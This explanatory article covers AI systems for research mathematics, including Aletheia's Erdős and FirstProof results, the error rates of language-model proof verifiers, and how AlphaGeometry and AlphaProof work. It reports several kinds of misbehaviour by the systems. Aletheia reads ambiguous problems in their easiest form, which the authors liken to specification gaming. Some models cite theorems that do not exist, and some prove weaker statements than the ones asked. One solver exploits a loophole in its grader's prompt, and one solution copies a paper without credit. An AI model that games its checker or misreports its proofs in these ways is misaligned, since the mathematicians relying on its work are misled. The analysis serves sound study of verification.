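DeepMind's experts judged that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself, and rated three as having negligible novelty. The exception was Problem 1051, whose proof now also has a Lean version. Mathematicians used Aletheia and Deep Think to generalise that result into one substantial enough for a paper.

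### Valid answers to the wrong question

The 50 answers in the middle row of the first table contained no mathematical error, but Aletheia had interpreted the question in a way Erdős didn't intend, which often made the problem trivial.

A conjecture by Erdős and Ernst Straus can illustrate how little it takes. It says that for every whole number n ≥ 2, the fraction 4/n equals 1/a + 1/b + 1/c for some positive whole numbers a, b and c. Suppose a website left out the word "positive". A solver could then use a negative number, and for every odd n ≥ 3,

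4/n = 1/((n − 1)/2) + 1/((n + 1)/2) − 1/(n(n² − 1)/4).

For example, n = 5 gives 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/30. The last denominator is always a whole number because 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. If n is even, with n = 2m, then 4/n = 1/m + 1/(2m) + 1/(2m). This proves the statement as written but makes no progress on the conjecture.

A verifier that checks each step would approve the proof, since every step is right. To reject it, the verifier would have to notice that a question this easy can't be the one Erdős was asking. A human expert would usually see that at once.

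Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia tends to interpret ambiguous questions in whatever way makes them easiest to answer. They compare this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal wording of a task but not its purpose. The loop may make this worse, because if the intended question is too hard for the generator, a draft that answers an easier one is the most likely to pass the verifier.

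### FirstProof, February 2026

FirstProof was a cleaner test because its organisers had not yet published the solutions. They had already solved all ten questions in their own research, with proofs of at most five pages. They released the questions on February 5, 2026, and the solutions on February 13.

Feng and colleagues copied the questions word for word into two versions of Aletheia. Run A used Gemini's February 2026 base model and run B used the January one. Both runs produced answers to the same six problems and nothing usable on the other four.

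| Problem | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

DeepMind's headline figure of six solved problems counts the better of the two runs' answers to each problem. Run A alone solved four, and run B solved five. Someone with only one run would have had one or two bad answers among the six, with no warning about which they were, because the verifier had approved them all.

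The three failures were of different kinds. On Problem 5, run B used an outdated meaning of "slice filtration", a way of breaking up certain objects in topology. The reviewers classed the answer as a misinterpretation and didn't check its mathematics further, though they agreed the question's wording was ambiguous. On Problem 8, run A's proof was too sketchy in important places. Both answers had passed DeepMind's extra post-loop check without changes.

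Run A's proof for Problem 7 contained a natural-looking but wrong argument. If a space is built from finitely many pieces, and a symmetry swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed, then gluing each pair into one point halves the Euler characteristic, so the original one must be even. This can fail for other spaces, and the proof never ruled them out.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used this proof as a case study for a checker based on GPT-5.4. The error is hard for a model to refute because the web has hardly any explicit counterexamples. An assumption that specialists leave unstated may also distract a model. To test whether the checker could find the real error, the researchers stated that assumption and removed a second argument that depended on the first.

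Human graders had trouble as well. DeepMind recorded verdicts on nine of the twelve answers before the deadline and later reversed three. Three experts had quickly accepted run A's proof for Problem 8, but a closer reading revealed gaps. DeepMind had guessed that run B's proof for Problem 7 was wrong, and it had listed a correct answer to Problem 10 as incorrect because of a miscommunication. The seven experts who assessed run B's proof for Problem 8 mostly agreed about the mathematics, and none reported an error, but they split over whether the vague steps needed more than the "minor revisions" a journal might request.

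OpenAI also entered an internal model and announced that its solutions to Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were highly likely to be correct. Its proof for Problem 2, which both of Aletheia's runs had solved, was convincing but wrong, and here too outside readers soon found the flaw. Experts regard the other five solutions as correct.

The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's statement that it ran the model "with limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and describes this as a breach of the project's rules. Together, the systems solved every problem except 1 and 3, even though a sketch of a solution to Problem 1 was already online.

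### Later rounds and their referee reports

In the first round, participants ran their own systems and people discussed the answers on an online forum. In the next two, the organisers ran every system themselves and had experts grade the anonymised solutions.

| Round | Longest human proof | Best single-prompt result | Best harness result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | 5 pages | 2 of 10 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 6 of 10 (Aletheia, best of two runs) |
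| June 2026 | 8 pages | 5 of 10 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 6 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best June score as "six or seven", because a technical fault stopped ProofCouncil on Problem 6, which its base model solved alone. The problems differ from round to round, so the table can't measure progress exactly. But the June problems were probably not easier than February's, because Abouzaid and colleagues had tried them beforehand on several models, including the standard version of GPT-5.5, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any.

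In the June results, GPT-5.5 Pro given a single prompt solved the same five problems as the UCLA harness built on it, at about a fortieth of the harness's cost.

According to the June referees, the AI systems often wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest one. This makes a proof harder to check, because most of the text is correct. On Problem 8, GPT-5.5 Pro's solution was mostly clear and readable, but it covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. The referees found those arguments insufficient and the cited works irrelevant.

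Citations hid several of the worst gaps:

- **Problem 4:** GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. The supposed result was essentially the statement to be proved, so the rest of the proof was trivial.
- **Problem 5:** GPT-5.5 Pro cited a real result but claimed that it holds everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that it can fail on a negligible set of cases. Closing that gap was the main difficulty of the problem. The referees noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.
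- **Problem 8:** ProofCouncil cited two papers for a key fact. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true but that proving it would take substantial work.

Harnesses again worked on questions other than the intended ones. On Problem 4, the UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus, the Princeton harness, tried to prove false statements on Problems 1 and 8.

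At the other extreme, ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 impressed all three of its referees. The problem asks whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-term pattern. The mathematicians who set the problem took four to five weeks to prove that the process can't. ProofCouncil used a different approach and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

In June, a solution could pass even if it failed to credit other people's work, as long as the mathematics was right. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, down to the letters in its diagrams, without citing it. The referees wrote that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this.

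In October the referees therefore scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's (First Proof, 2026). Even ProofCouncil received negative average marks for exposition on a third of its solutions.

A system that declines to answer some problems can still get others wrong. Three of Siege's five October solutions were correct, a conditional accuracy of 60%. ProofCouncil answered every problem and got 90% right.

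A harness can't make up for a weak base model either. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Humanize as running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. Humanize cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the problems. The reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then ten months old.

### The eigenweights paper

Aletheia's most independent result came from a question in arithmetic geometry, which uses geometric methods to study whole-number problems. In the 1950s, Friedrich Hirzebruch proved that certain numbers attached to one space are a fixed multiple of those attached to a simpler companion space. Feng, Yun and Zhang had found an arithmetic version in which the fixed multiple is replaced by a more complicated operation, determined by constants called eigenweights. They had calculated some examples but had no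 general formula.

The project began by accident. The researchers had contributed one family of eigenweights, whose answer they already knew, to an internal DeepMind benchmark. When an earlier version of Deep Think eventually solved it, they liked its solution better than their own and put it in their paper. They then gave Aletheia the general question. It found a formula using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that they didn't know, and settled several questions their paper had left open.

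Feng and colleagues report that the AI produced all the mathematical content of *Eigenweights for Arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* without human intervention. Deep Think on its own failed on all three prompts used for the paper. DeepMind rates the result as publishable but not a major advance.

People still developed the theory that made the question meaningful, recognised that the general case was worth asking about, and wrote the prompts. A human author also wrote the final text from Aletheia's output. The mathematicians involved hold that only humans should be a paper's authors, because an author must answer for everything in it, including whether it properly credits earlier work.

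People also selected this result from a wider effort to test models on research problems, and on most of those problems the AI made no progress without help. The eigenweights paper therefore shows that a loop can produce publishable mathematics by itself, but not that it can do so reliably when given a problem.

The division of labour varied in DeepMind's other collaborations. For a paper on independent sets, which physicists use to model gas molecules that repel one another, Aletheia suggested the overall strategy and the human authors wrote the rigorous proof. For a paper on decision-making algorithms, the authors already had a proof that was adequate for their purpose, and Aletheia found a better bound.

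### How far later models have moved on

Aletheia's Erdős results were out of date almost as soon as DeepMind published them, because they came from a November 2025 base model that Feng and colleagues call substantially weaker than the January 2026 one. DeepMind has since worked on Erdős problems with AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean.

By the spring of 2026, AI was solving much better-known problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites OpenAI's May 20 announcement that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a central conjecture in discrete geometry about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), the counterexample came from a general-purpose reasoning model, and humans have verified a shorter version. Liu recounts that on August 1 OpenAI released its model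 Astra's results on ten open problems, with Lean proofs for all ten.

OpenAI's mass release of October 6 is the closest comparison with the Erdős study, because the number of problems attempted is known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. In the Erdős study, Aletheia produced the first full solutions to two of 700 problems, or about 0.3%.

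The two figures come from different sets of problems and different standards of review. Specialists examined Aletheia's answers before DeepMind published its counts. OpenAI's release included complete Lean proofs for 42% of its results. OpenAI had to repair 14 proofs within four days, in addition to the three it withdrew. It published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a separate verifier and how much from a stronger model.

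## How much does a language-model verifier's approval prove?

A verifier's approval is evidence that a proof is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the drafts as well as on the verifier. In DeepMind's Erdős study, where few drafts were correct, 137 of the 200 graded approvals were flawed. Three numbers determine what an approval is worth:

- p is the share of drafts that are correct.
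- s is the probability that the verifier approves a correct draft.
- f is the probability that it approves a wrong one.

A share ps of all drafts is correct and approved, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and approved. The probability that an approved proof is correct is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 5% of drafts are correct (p = 0.05), and the verifier approves 90% of correct drafts (s = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). Out of 1,000 drafts, it approves 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. So only 45 of the 140 approved proofs, or 32%, are correct, even though the verifier judges 90% of drafts correctly.

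An approval multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by s/f, which is 9 here, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19. Reducing f helps much more than raising s. If the verifier never rejected a correct proof, the probability that an approved draft is correct would rise only from 32% to 34%, while halving f would raise it to 49%.

### What repeated passes add

If the five readings in Huang and Yang's pipeline are independent, hardly any wrong proofs pass them all, and more than 99.9% of approved proofs are correct.

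Now suppose that 5% of wrong proofs contain a fault the verifier can't recognise, so it approves them every time. The average f stays at 0.1 if the verifier approves the other wrong proofs about 5.3% of the time. Requiring five passes removes nearly all of those other proofs but none of the 5%, and the share of approved proofs that are correct falls to about 38%.

| Passes required | Correct, if errors are independent | Correct, if 5% of wrong proofs always pass |
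| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 3 | 97% | 43% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 27% |

In the last column, requiring more than two passes makes an approval weaker evidence that a proof is correct, because the extra readings keep rejecting correct proofs but there are hardly any wrong ones left that they can catch. If the verifier always objects to the same correct proofs, the figure levels off at about 49% instead of falling. DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 checks have the same weakness.

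Repeated checks catch oversights, since randomness in the model's output can lead it to examine a step it skimmed the first time. But the same model is reading the same text, so repetition can't supply a counterexample the model has never learned.

The loop makes this worse because the reviser changes whatever the verifier flags and may leave the rest alone. After several rounds, the remaining faults are mostly ones the verifier misses. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cognitive well" for the result, in which the draft settles into a wrong proof that both solver and grader rate as basically correct.

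One team ran the Huang–Yang pipeline on the 30 problems of IMO-ProofBench Advanced, and on 28 of them it produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks in five separate calls. A grader with a reference solution judged most of these solutions completely wrong. Human experts gave the pipeline 24% of the available marks, the equivalent of about seven complete solutions. Dang and colleagues found that the solver had exploited a loophole in the grader's prompt. This is strong evidence against Huang and Yang's impression that a few more runs will very likely catch any critical error the verifier misses.

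### Long searches

A loop that keeps trying also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. If f = 0.02 and the verifier reads fifty wrong drafts with unrelated faults, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

To keep this risk below 5%, f would have to be about 0.001. If the statement is false or too hard for the generator, every draft is wrong, and the search can end only in abstention or a false acceptance. An approval on the fiftieth draft deserves less trust than one on the first, because p is probably small after 49 failures.

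A formal checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A sound checker has f = 0, so the chance of a false acceptance stays zero however many attempts it checks. A formal system can therefore try as many proofs as its compute budget allows without making the final approval less reliable, though the guarantee covers only the formal statement.

### Measured error rates

The values of s and f above are illustrative. Estimating real ones requires comparing a grader's verdicts with those of experts. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent comparison. Its grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads each answer eight times alongside a reference solution and rejects the answer if any reading produces an objection. Experts then marked 600 answers to university textbook problems without seeing the grader's verdicts.

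After weighting the sample to represent all the answers, Fang and colleagues found that 8.7% of the answers that passed all eight readings were wrong and 18.1% of the rejected answers were right. When exactly one of the eight readings objected, the answer was right 68% of the time, so requiring all eight readings to approve discards many good proofs.

Their figures also show that the readings are far from independent. On the most unfavourable assumptions, a single reading missed the fault in about a third of wrong answers. Eight independent readings would then let through roughly one wrong answer in 9,000, but the actual readings let through about one in 14.

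The 8.7% looks reassuring partly because about half the answers were correct. The same data imply that s is about 81% and f about 7%. If only 5% of drafts were correct, about 38% of the approvals from a grader with those rates would be right. The rates would probably be worse on research problems, since the answers in this data came from fairly small models and the grader had a solution to compare them with.

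Some of the errors are disagreements about standards. Two experts independently marked 180 of the answers and agreed on 89% of them, only slightly more than the 86% agreement between the grader and the experts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports similar results.

 

The paper's rule passes a proof only if three cheap judges all pass it. It disagreed with human graders on 121 of 1,000 proofs, passing 45 that the humans failed and failing 76 that the humans passed. But 32 of the 45 had human grades of 4 or 5 out of 7. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such proofs up to a pass or down to 0 or 1.

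Language-model verifiers can miss many of the errors in research proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. After eight runs, verifiers based on GPT-5.4 mini had still missed about 40% of the errors. The paper also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs from FirstProof's second batch, in which human referees had identified 24 errors. Reading each proof whole, GPT-5.5 found 54% of them. A verifier that misses an error may still reject the proof for another fault.

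### Giving the grader a reference proof

*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026), a set of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers, makes grading easier by giving the verifier the published proof along with the theorem, its context and the candidate proof. The verifier, a cheap model called Gemini 3.1 Flash, judges each candidate four times, and the candidate is accepted if at least three verdicts are favourable. Its instructions are to tolerate trivial omissions but reject logical gaps, unauthorised assumptions, misused variables and wrong bounds.

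On 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs labelled by experts, the verifier was right more than 90% of the time. If it was right on exactly 90% and its errors were evenly split between the two groups, then s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the values in the first example. Paparas and colleagues call the 100 proofs a held-out set, but they also describe tuning the prompt automatically on this labelled data, so the accuracy on new proofs may be lower.

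A reference proof helps a model grade a candidate proof because the model can compare the candidate's crucial step with one that works. The reference is less useful when the candidate uses a different approach, and open problems have no reference proof. The accuracy of graders that use references is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a verifier is in a research loop, where it has to work without one.

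### Checking one step at a time

Step-level verification isolates each deduction together with the assumptions it may use. In the version in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, an agent splits the proof into steps and tries to write out each one in more detail. For every step it records three things:

- the local context, meaning the definitions, assumptions and earlier results from the proof that still apply at that point
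- any outside theorem the step uses, with its exact statement and either a proof or a precise source
- the routine rules of logic and algebra that connect these to the conclusion

Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" if the detailed version is complete, and "flawed" only if the agent can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. The agent then re-examines the supposed error to make sure it isn't a quibble. It accepts the proof only when every step is verified, and gives up after five rounds without progress.

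The draft goes straight from n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) to "8 divides n² − 1". The local context contains the equation, and the step cites no outside theorem. Routine algebra on the equation shows only that 4 divides n² − 1, so the step is incomplete until the agent shows that k(k + 1) is even. The agent can verify the step if it can show this from basic facts about consecutive integers. Otherwise the step stays open, since nothing in the draft is false.

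The test used 21 proofs from FirstProof, 10 wrong and 11 correct. The results are averages over three trials.

| Method | Wrong proofs accepted, of 10 | Correct proofs rejected, of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Step-level agent | 0 | 3 |

Zero false acceptances in ten is encouraging, but a verifier with an f as high as 26% would still get this result about one time in twenty. The sentence-by-sentence method made three errors in total, as the agent did, so dividing the text may account for much of the improvement. The agent rejected three correct proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one, it objected that a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal, though experts in the area assume it has none.

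Barkallah and colleagues go further by having a model rewrite the proof as modules before checking it. Each module has its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each one separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. A final model call determines which objections matter.

One example comes from a wrong solution to an Olympiad problem. An early result showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements are easy to confuse in a long proof. In the module, the premise and the conclusion supposedly drawn from it are next to each other, and the verifier caught the error.

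On the FirstProof proofs, one run of this method found 66% of the errors that referees had found, compared with 54% for reading the proof whole, and about the same share of objections were valid under both methods. Repeating the whole-proof reading barely helped, while repeating the module checks raised the share of errors found to 71%. Changing what the verifier reads therefore helped more than having it reread the same text. The sample is small, though, and a model may fix a faulty step without saying so when it rewrites the proof into modules. Barkallah and colleagues can run a further check that compares the modules with the original.

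A proof can also be correct at every step but prove the wrong theorem, so Barkallah and colleagues first ask the model whether the statement in the proof matches the assigned problem. This check could catch a harness that proves a weaker theorem than the one requested, but it wouldn't help if the problem was badly worded.

### Using different models

A second model may detect errors that the first can't. The o3-based grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* made errors on 28.9% of o3's own proofs, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of proofs from the other two sources.

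Paparas and colleagues used Colosseum, an internal Google harness, to test cross-checking. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so counting the votes did little to distinguish correct proofs from wrong ones. Critiques by another model were much more informative, ranking a correct proof above a wrong one roughly 85–90% of the time.

The team then ran Colosseum once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The runs solved 162 and 165 of the 300 problems, respectively, and together they solved 217. Using eight critiques by one model to choose between the two proofs gave 213 correct solutions, close to the maximum of 217. But choosing between two proofs is easier than deciding whether either is good enough. All these scores also come from TCS-Bench's own Gemini-based verifier.

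Models from different companies can still share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. With n = 9 and the measured r = 0.391, this is about 2.2. However many such judges someone adds, the total can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli used older models and everyday sentences, some of them ambiguous, so the correlation for proofs may be different.

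There is some evidence of the same problem in mathematics. Twelve of the 30 groups of proofs that Yang and colleagues collected for ProofVerifier failed a human audit, even though models from three companies had all agreed on the labels.

Changing the judge can also change a system's score. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored proofs of 398 theorems by majority vote among three GPT-5.5 readings, then rescored them with Claude Opus 4.8. The number of problems counted as solved fell from 84 to 72 for a loop in which prover and verifier discuss a draft, and rose from 101 to 103 for a harness that plans the proof as a set of lemmas. These totals don't show which judge was right. One author checked ten proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted and found them all correct, but that sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate.

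### Asking for a refutation

A verifier that only looks for faults may never test whether a lemma is false. Dang and colleagues' pipeline, Momus, tests this directly. When drafts stall, a model picks out the unproved claims they depend on. Solvers that haven't seen the drafts then try to prove each claim, and others try to prove its negation. For example, if a draft on odd squares depended on "k is always even", the second group could refute it with the case k = 1. The pipeline stores whatever it proves, so the next round of solvers can drop a refuted claim.

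With the same base model, Momus scored more than twice as high as the Huang–Yang pipeline on the expert-graded IMO-ProofBench Advanced, at less than a tenth of the cost. Momus also uses different grading prompts and keeps several drafts under consideration, so the gain can't be credited to the refutations alone. Language models still judge both the proofs and the refutations, and the method works only if the model identifies the doubtful claim. In FirstProof's second batch, Momus tried to prove false statements on two problems.

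### What a report adds to a verdict

If a verifier approves a proof without explanation, the reader has nothing to check. A report of an error usually includes a specific claim, such as that a line is false when n = 3 or that a theorem needs a condition the proof never establishes. A mathematician can test that claim without trusting the verifier or rereading the whole proof.

A report on an approved proof can be useful too. The step-level agent lists every outside theorem the proof uses, with the statement as used and the support for it. If support is missing, the agent marks the later steps that depend on that theorem as only conditionally established. A specialist with an hour to check the proof could start with this list, since citations hid some of the worst gaps in the FirstProof solutions.

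A verifier's report can give the wrong reasons even when its verdict is right. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory proofs, human experts blamed the errors on one topic on invented facts, while the model judge blamed the choice of algorithm. Experts also disagree with each other. When two of Fang and colleagues' markers both rejected an answer, they named the same first faulty step only 53% of the time.

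## How do AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof find proofs?

In 2024 Google DeepMind announced two systems in which a neural network suggests moves but does not check whether the steps are valid. AlphaGeometry uses its own deduction program to prove theorems in plane geometry, and AlphaProof works in Lean. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Newer systems have outperformed both.

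### A deduction engine and a supply of new points

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that AlphaGeometry alternates between two parts. The first is a symbolic engine, an ordinary program that starts from the facts in the problem and applies a fixed list of rules of the form "if X, then Y". Each new fact may allow more rules to apply. The engine continues until it reaches the theorem or can derive no new facts.

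Part of the engine does algebra by writing equalities between angles, lengths or ratios as linear equations and combining them. For example, if the lengths a, b, c and d satisfy a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then 2b and 2d both equal a + c, so b = d. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

The engine can reason only about points already in the diagram. Many Olympiad proofs need an extra point, and there are infinitely many to choose from. When the engine stalls, a language model proposes a point, and the engine runs again on the larger diagram.

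Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine gets nowhere, so the language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. The proof is then short:

1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint.
2. AB = AC by assumption, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD.
3. The two triangles have equal sides, so the angles ABD and ACD are equal.
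4. B, D and C lie on one line, so these are the angles at B and C in the original triangle.

A bad suggestion from AlphaGeometry's language model only wastes time, because adding a point to the diagram can't make a false theorem true as long as the point exists. The model can't add claims about the diagram, so the correctness of the proof doesn't depend on it. In a prose loop, the generator can write a false lemma and the verifier may accept it.

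### A hundred million synthetic theorems

Very few geometry proofs existed in a form that a machine could read. Trinh and colleagues therefore trained the language model entirely on theorems that they generated with the engine:

1. A program builds a random diagram.
2. The engine derives every fact it can.
3. For each fact, the program traces back through the deductions to find which premises the proof needs.
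4. If the proof needs a point that the statement of the theorem doesn't, the program moves that point from the problem into the proof.

Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC. The engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal, and the trace shows that the proof uses D. The theorem can be stated without D, so the program deletes D from the problem and puts "construct the midpoint D" at the start of the proof. From examples like this, the model learns to propose points that a problem doesn't mention.

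The process started from nearly a billion random sets of premises and produced 100 million different theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs included an added construction. None of the theorems matched the Olympiad problems in the test. The language model had only 151 million parameters, and its training data included no proofs written by people.

### Results on past Olympiad problems

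Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 Olympiad problems set since 2000. Its input language could express about 75% of the geometry problems from those years, but not geometric inequalities or combinatorial geometry.

| Method | Problems solved, of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Engine with human-designed recipes for adding points | 18 |
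| AlphaGeometry, as announced | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 |

Wu's method, a procedure from the 1970s, turns a whole geometry problem into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues credited it with solving 10 of the problems, but *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024) notes that later work raised the figure to 15. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports the combined score of 27.

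A later experiment makes it less clear that the rise from 14 to 25 came from the language model choosing points well. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) also solved 25 of the 30 problems by adding points at random. They solved 28 with simple preferences, such as for points where three lines meet. Neither method used a neural network.

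Their engine was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and slightly more capable, so the difference in results doesn't depend only on how each method chose points. But they also tested the methods on 409 other problems, with roughly the same number of attempts for each. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, choosing points at random solved 50%, and choosing them by the simple preferences solved 64%. A fast engine that can test thousands of constructions seems to have mattered at least as much as the language model's choices.

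AlphaGeometry 2 improved both the engine and the language model. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new engine took an average of 3.4 seconds on a set of hard problems, compared with almost 20 minutes for the old one. The language models were larger and trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems, half of them with added points. Several searches ran in parallel and shared the facts they proved.

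The new engine could also handle two names for the same point. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where line a meets the circle, and prove that X′ lies on b. Then X′ is on both lines, so it must be X. The first engine couldn't represent this argument because it treated differently named points as distinct.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems covering all the Olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024, while its predecessor solved 27. Chervonyi and colleagues put the average gold medallist's score at 40.9. AlphaGeometry 2's language couldn't express six of the eight problems it didn't solve. The system also solved 20 of 30 harder problems that had been proposed for the Olympiad but never used.

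### What an AlphaGeometry proof rests on

AlphaGeometry's proofs are formal in that each step follows a rule in an exact language. But no small kernel reduces them to axioms, so a reader who accepts a proof must trust the engine's list of rules, the code that applies them, and the way the engine treats the diagram.

Sicca and colleagues found that the engine also used rules that were not on the list and existed only in the program code. An error in one of these rules could affect any proof that relied on it.

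The diagram is a less obvious source of risk. The engine stores numerical coordinates for every point, which amount to one accurate drawing of the problem. Many geometric rules have side conditions, such as three points not lying on a line. The engine checks these conditions in the drawing instead of proving them. According to Sicca and colleagues, in rare cases it also takes a fact for the proof directly from the drawing.

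People also check conditions in a drawing when they solve geometry problems, and it usually works, but a drawing shows only one case. For example, two triangles with two pairs of equal sides and one pair of equal angles that aren't between those sides may still have different shapes, unless, for instance, the side opposite the angle is the longer of the two. If that side is longer in the drawing but not in every figure the problem allows, a proof that relies on it covers only some of the cases. AlphaGeometry 2 writes these diagram checks into the proof as explicit statements, so a reader can at least see where the proof relies on them.

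Duan and colleagues found an error in one of the 25 proofs that DeepMind announced, in step 9 of the solution to Problem 1 from 2020. The step combines an angle measured from the line NM with one measured from the line NE. This works only if M, N and E lie on one line, which the proof never establishes. A numerical check wouldn't catch the gap if the points do line up in the drawing, because it tests only whether a fact is true there. Duan and colleagues therefore count 24 solved problems, and had an Olympiad gold medallist read their own system's proofs.

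Lean's kernel would have required proofs that the three points are collinear and that every side condition holds. Trinh and colleagues avoided Lean because stating most Olympiad geometry problems in it required a great deal of groundwork. In August 2025, *LeanGeo* still described geometry results in Lean as scarce.

### AlphaProof and proof as a game

AlphaProof uses Lean. DeepMind announced the system in July 2024 and published the details in *Nature* in November 2025. The paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), describes proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position consists of the known facts and remaining goals that Lean displays at that point in the proof. Each move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain.

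The theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n can be proved in four steps. The assumption that n is odd has the label `hn`.

| Move | What remains to prove |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | 8 divides n² − 1 |
| `obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := hn` | 8 divides (2k + 1)² − 1 |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := Int.even_mul_succ_self k` | The same, but now with the fact that k(k + 1) = m + m |
| `use m` | (2k + 1)² − 1 = 8m |
| `linear_combination 4 * hm` | Nothing |

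The second move cites a Mathlib theorem that k(k + 1) is always even, the fact missing from the earlier faulty prose draft. Lean rejects illegal moves, but a legal move can still be bad. For example, playing `use k` right after the first move would leave (2k + 1)² − 1 = 8k to prove, which is false when k = 2.

In AlphaProof, a neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics for each position in a proof and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and builds a tree of the resulting positions, mostly exploring the branches that look promising. DeepMind adapted this method from AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go. Because AlphaProof has no opponent, it doesn't have to commit to a move as a chess program does, and can keep the whole tree open until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit.

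Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. Each move subtracts one point from the score, but after a split AlphaProof counts only the part with the longest proof. A split into parts that need 6 and 7 moves therefore scores −7, while one into parts that need 3 and 10 scores −10, although both total 13 moves. This rewards the network for dividing a problem evenly. The search also prioritizes the part that looks hardest, since the whole proof fails if any part does.

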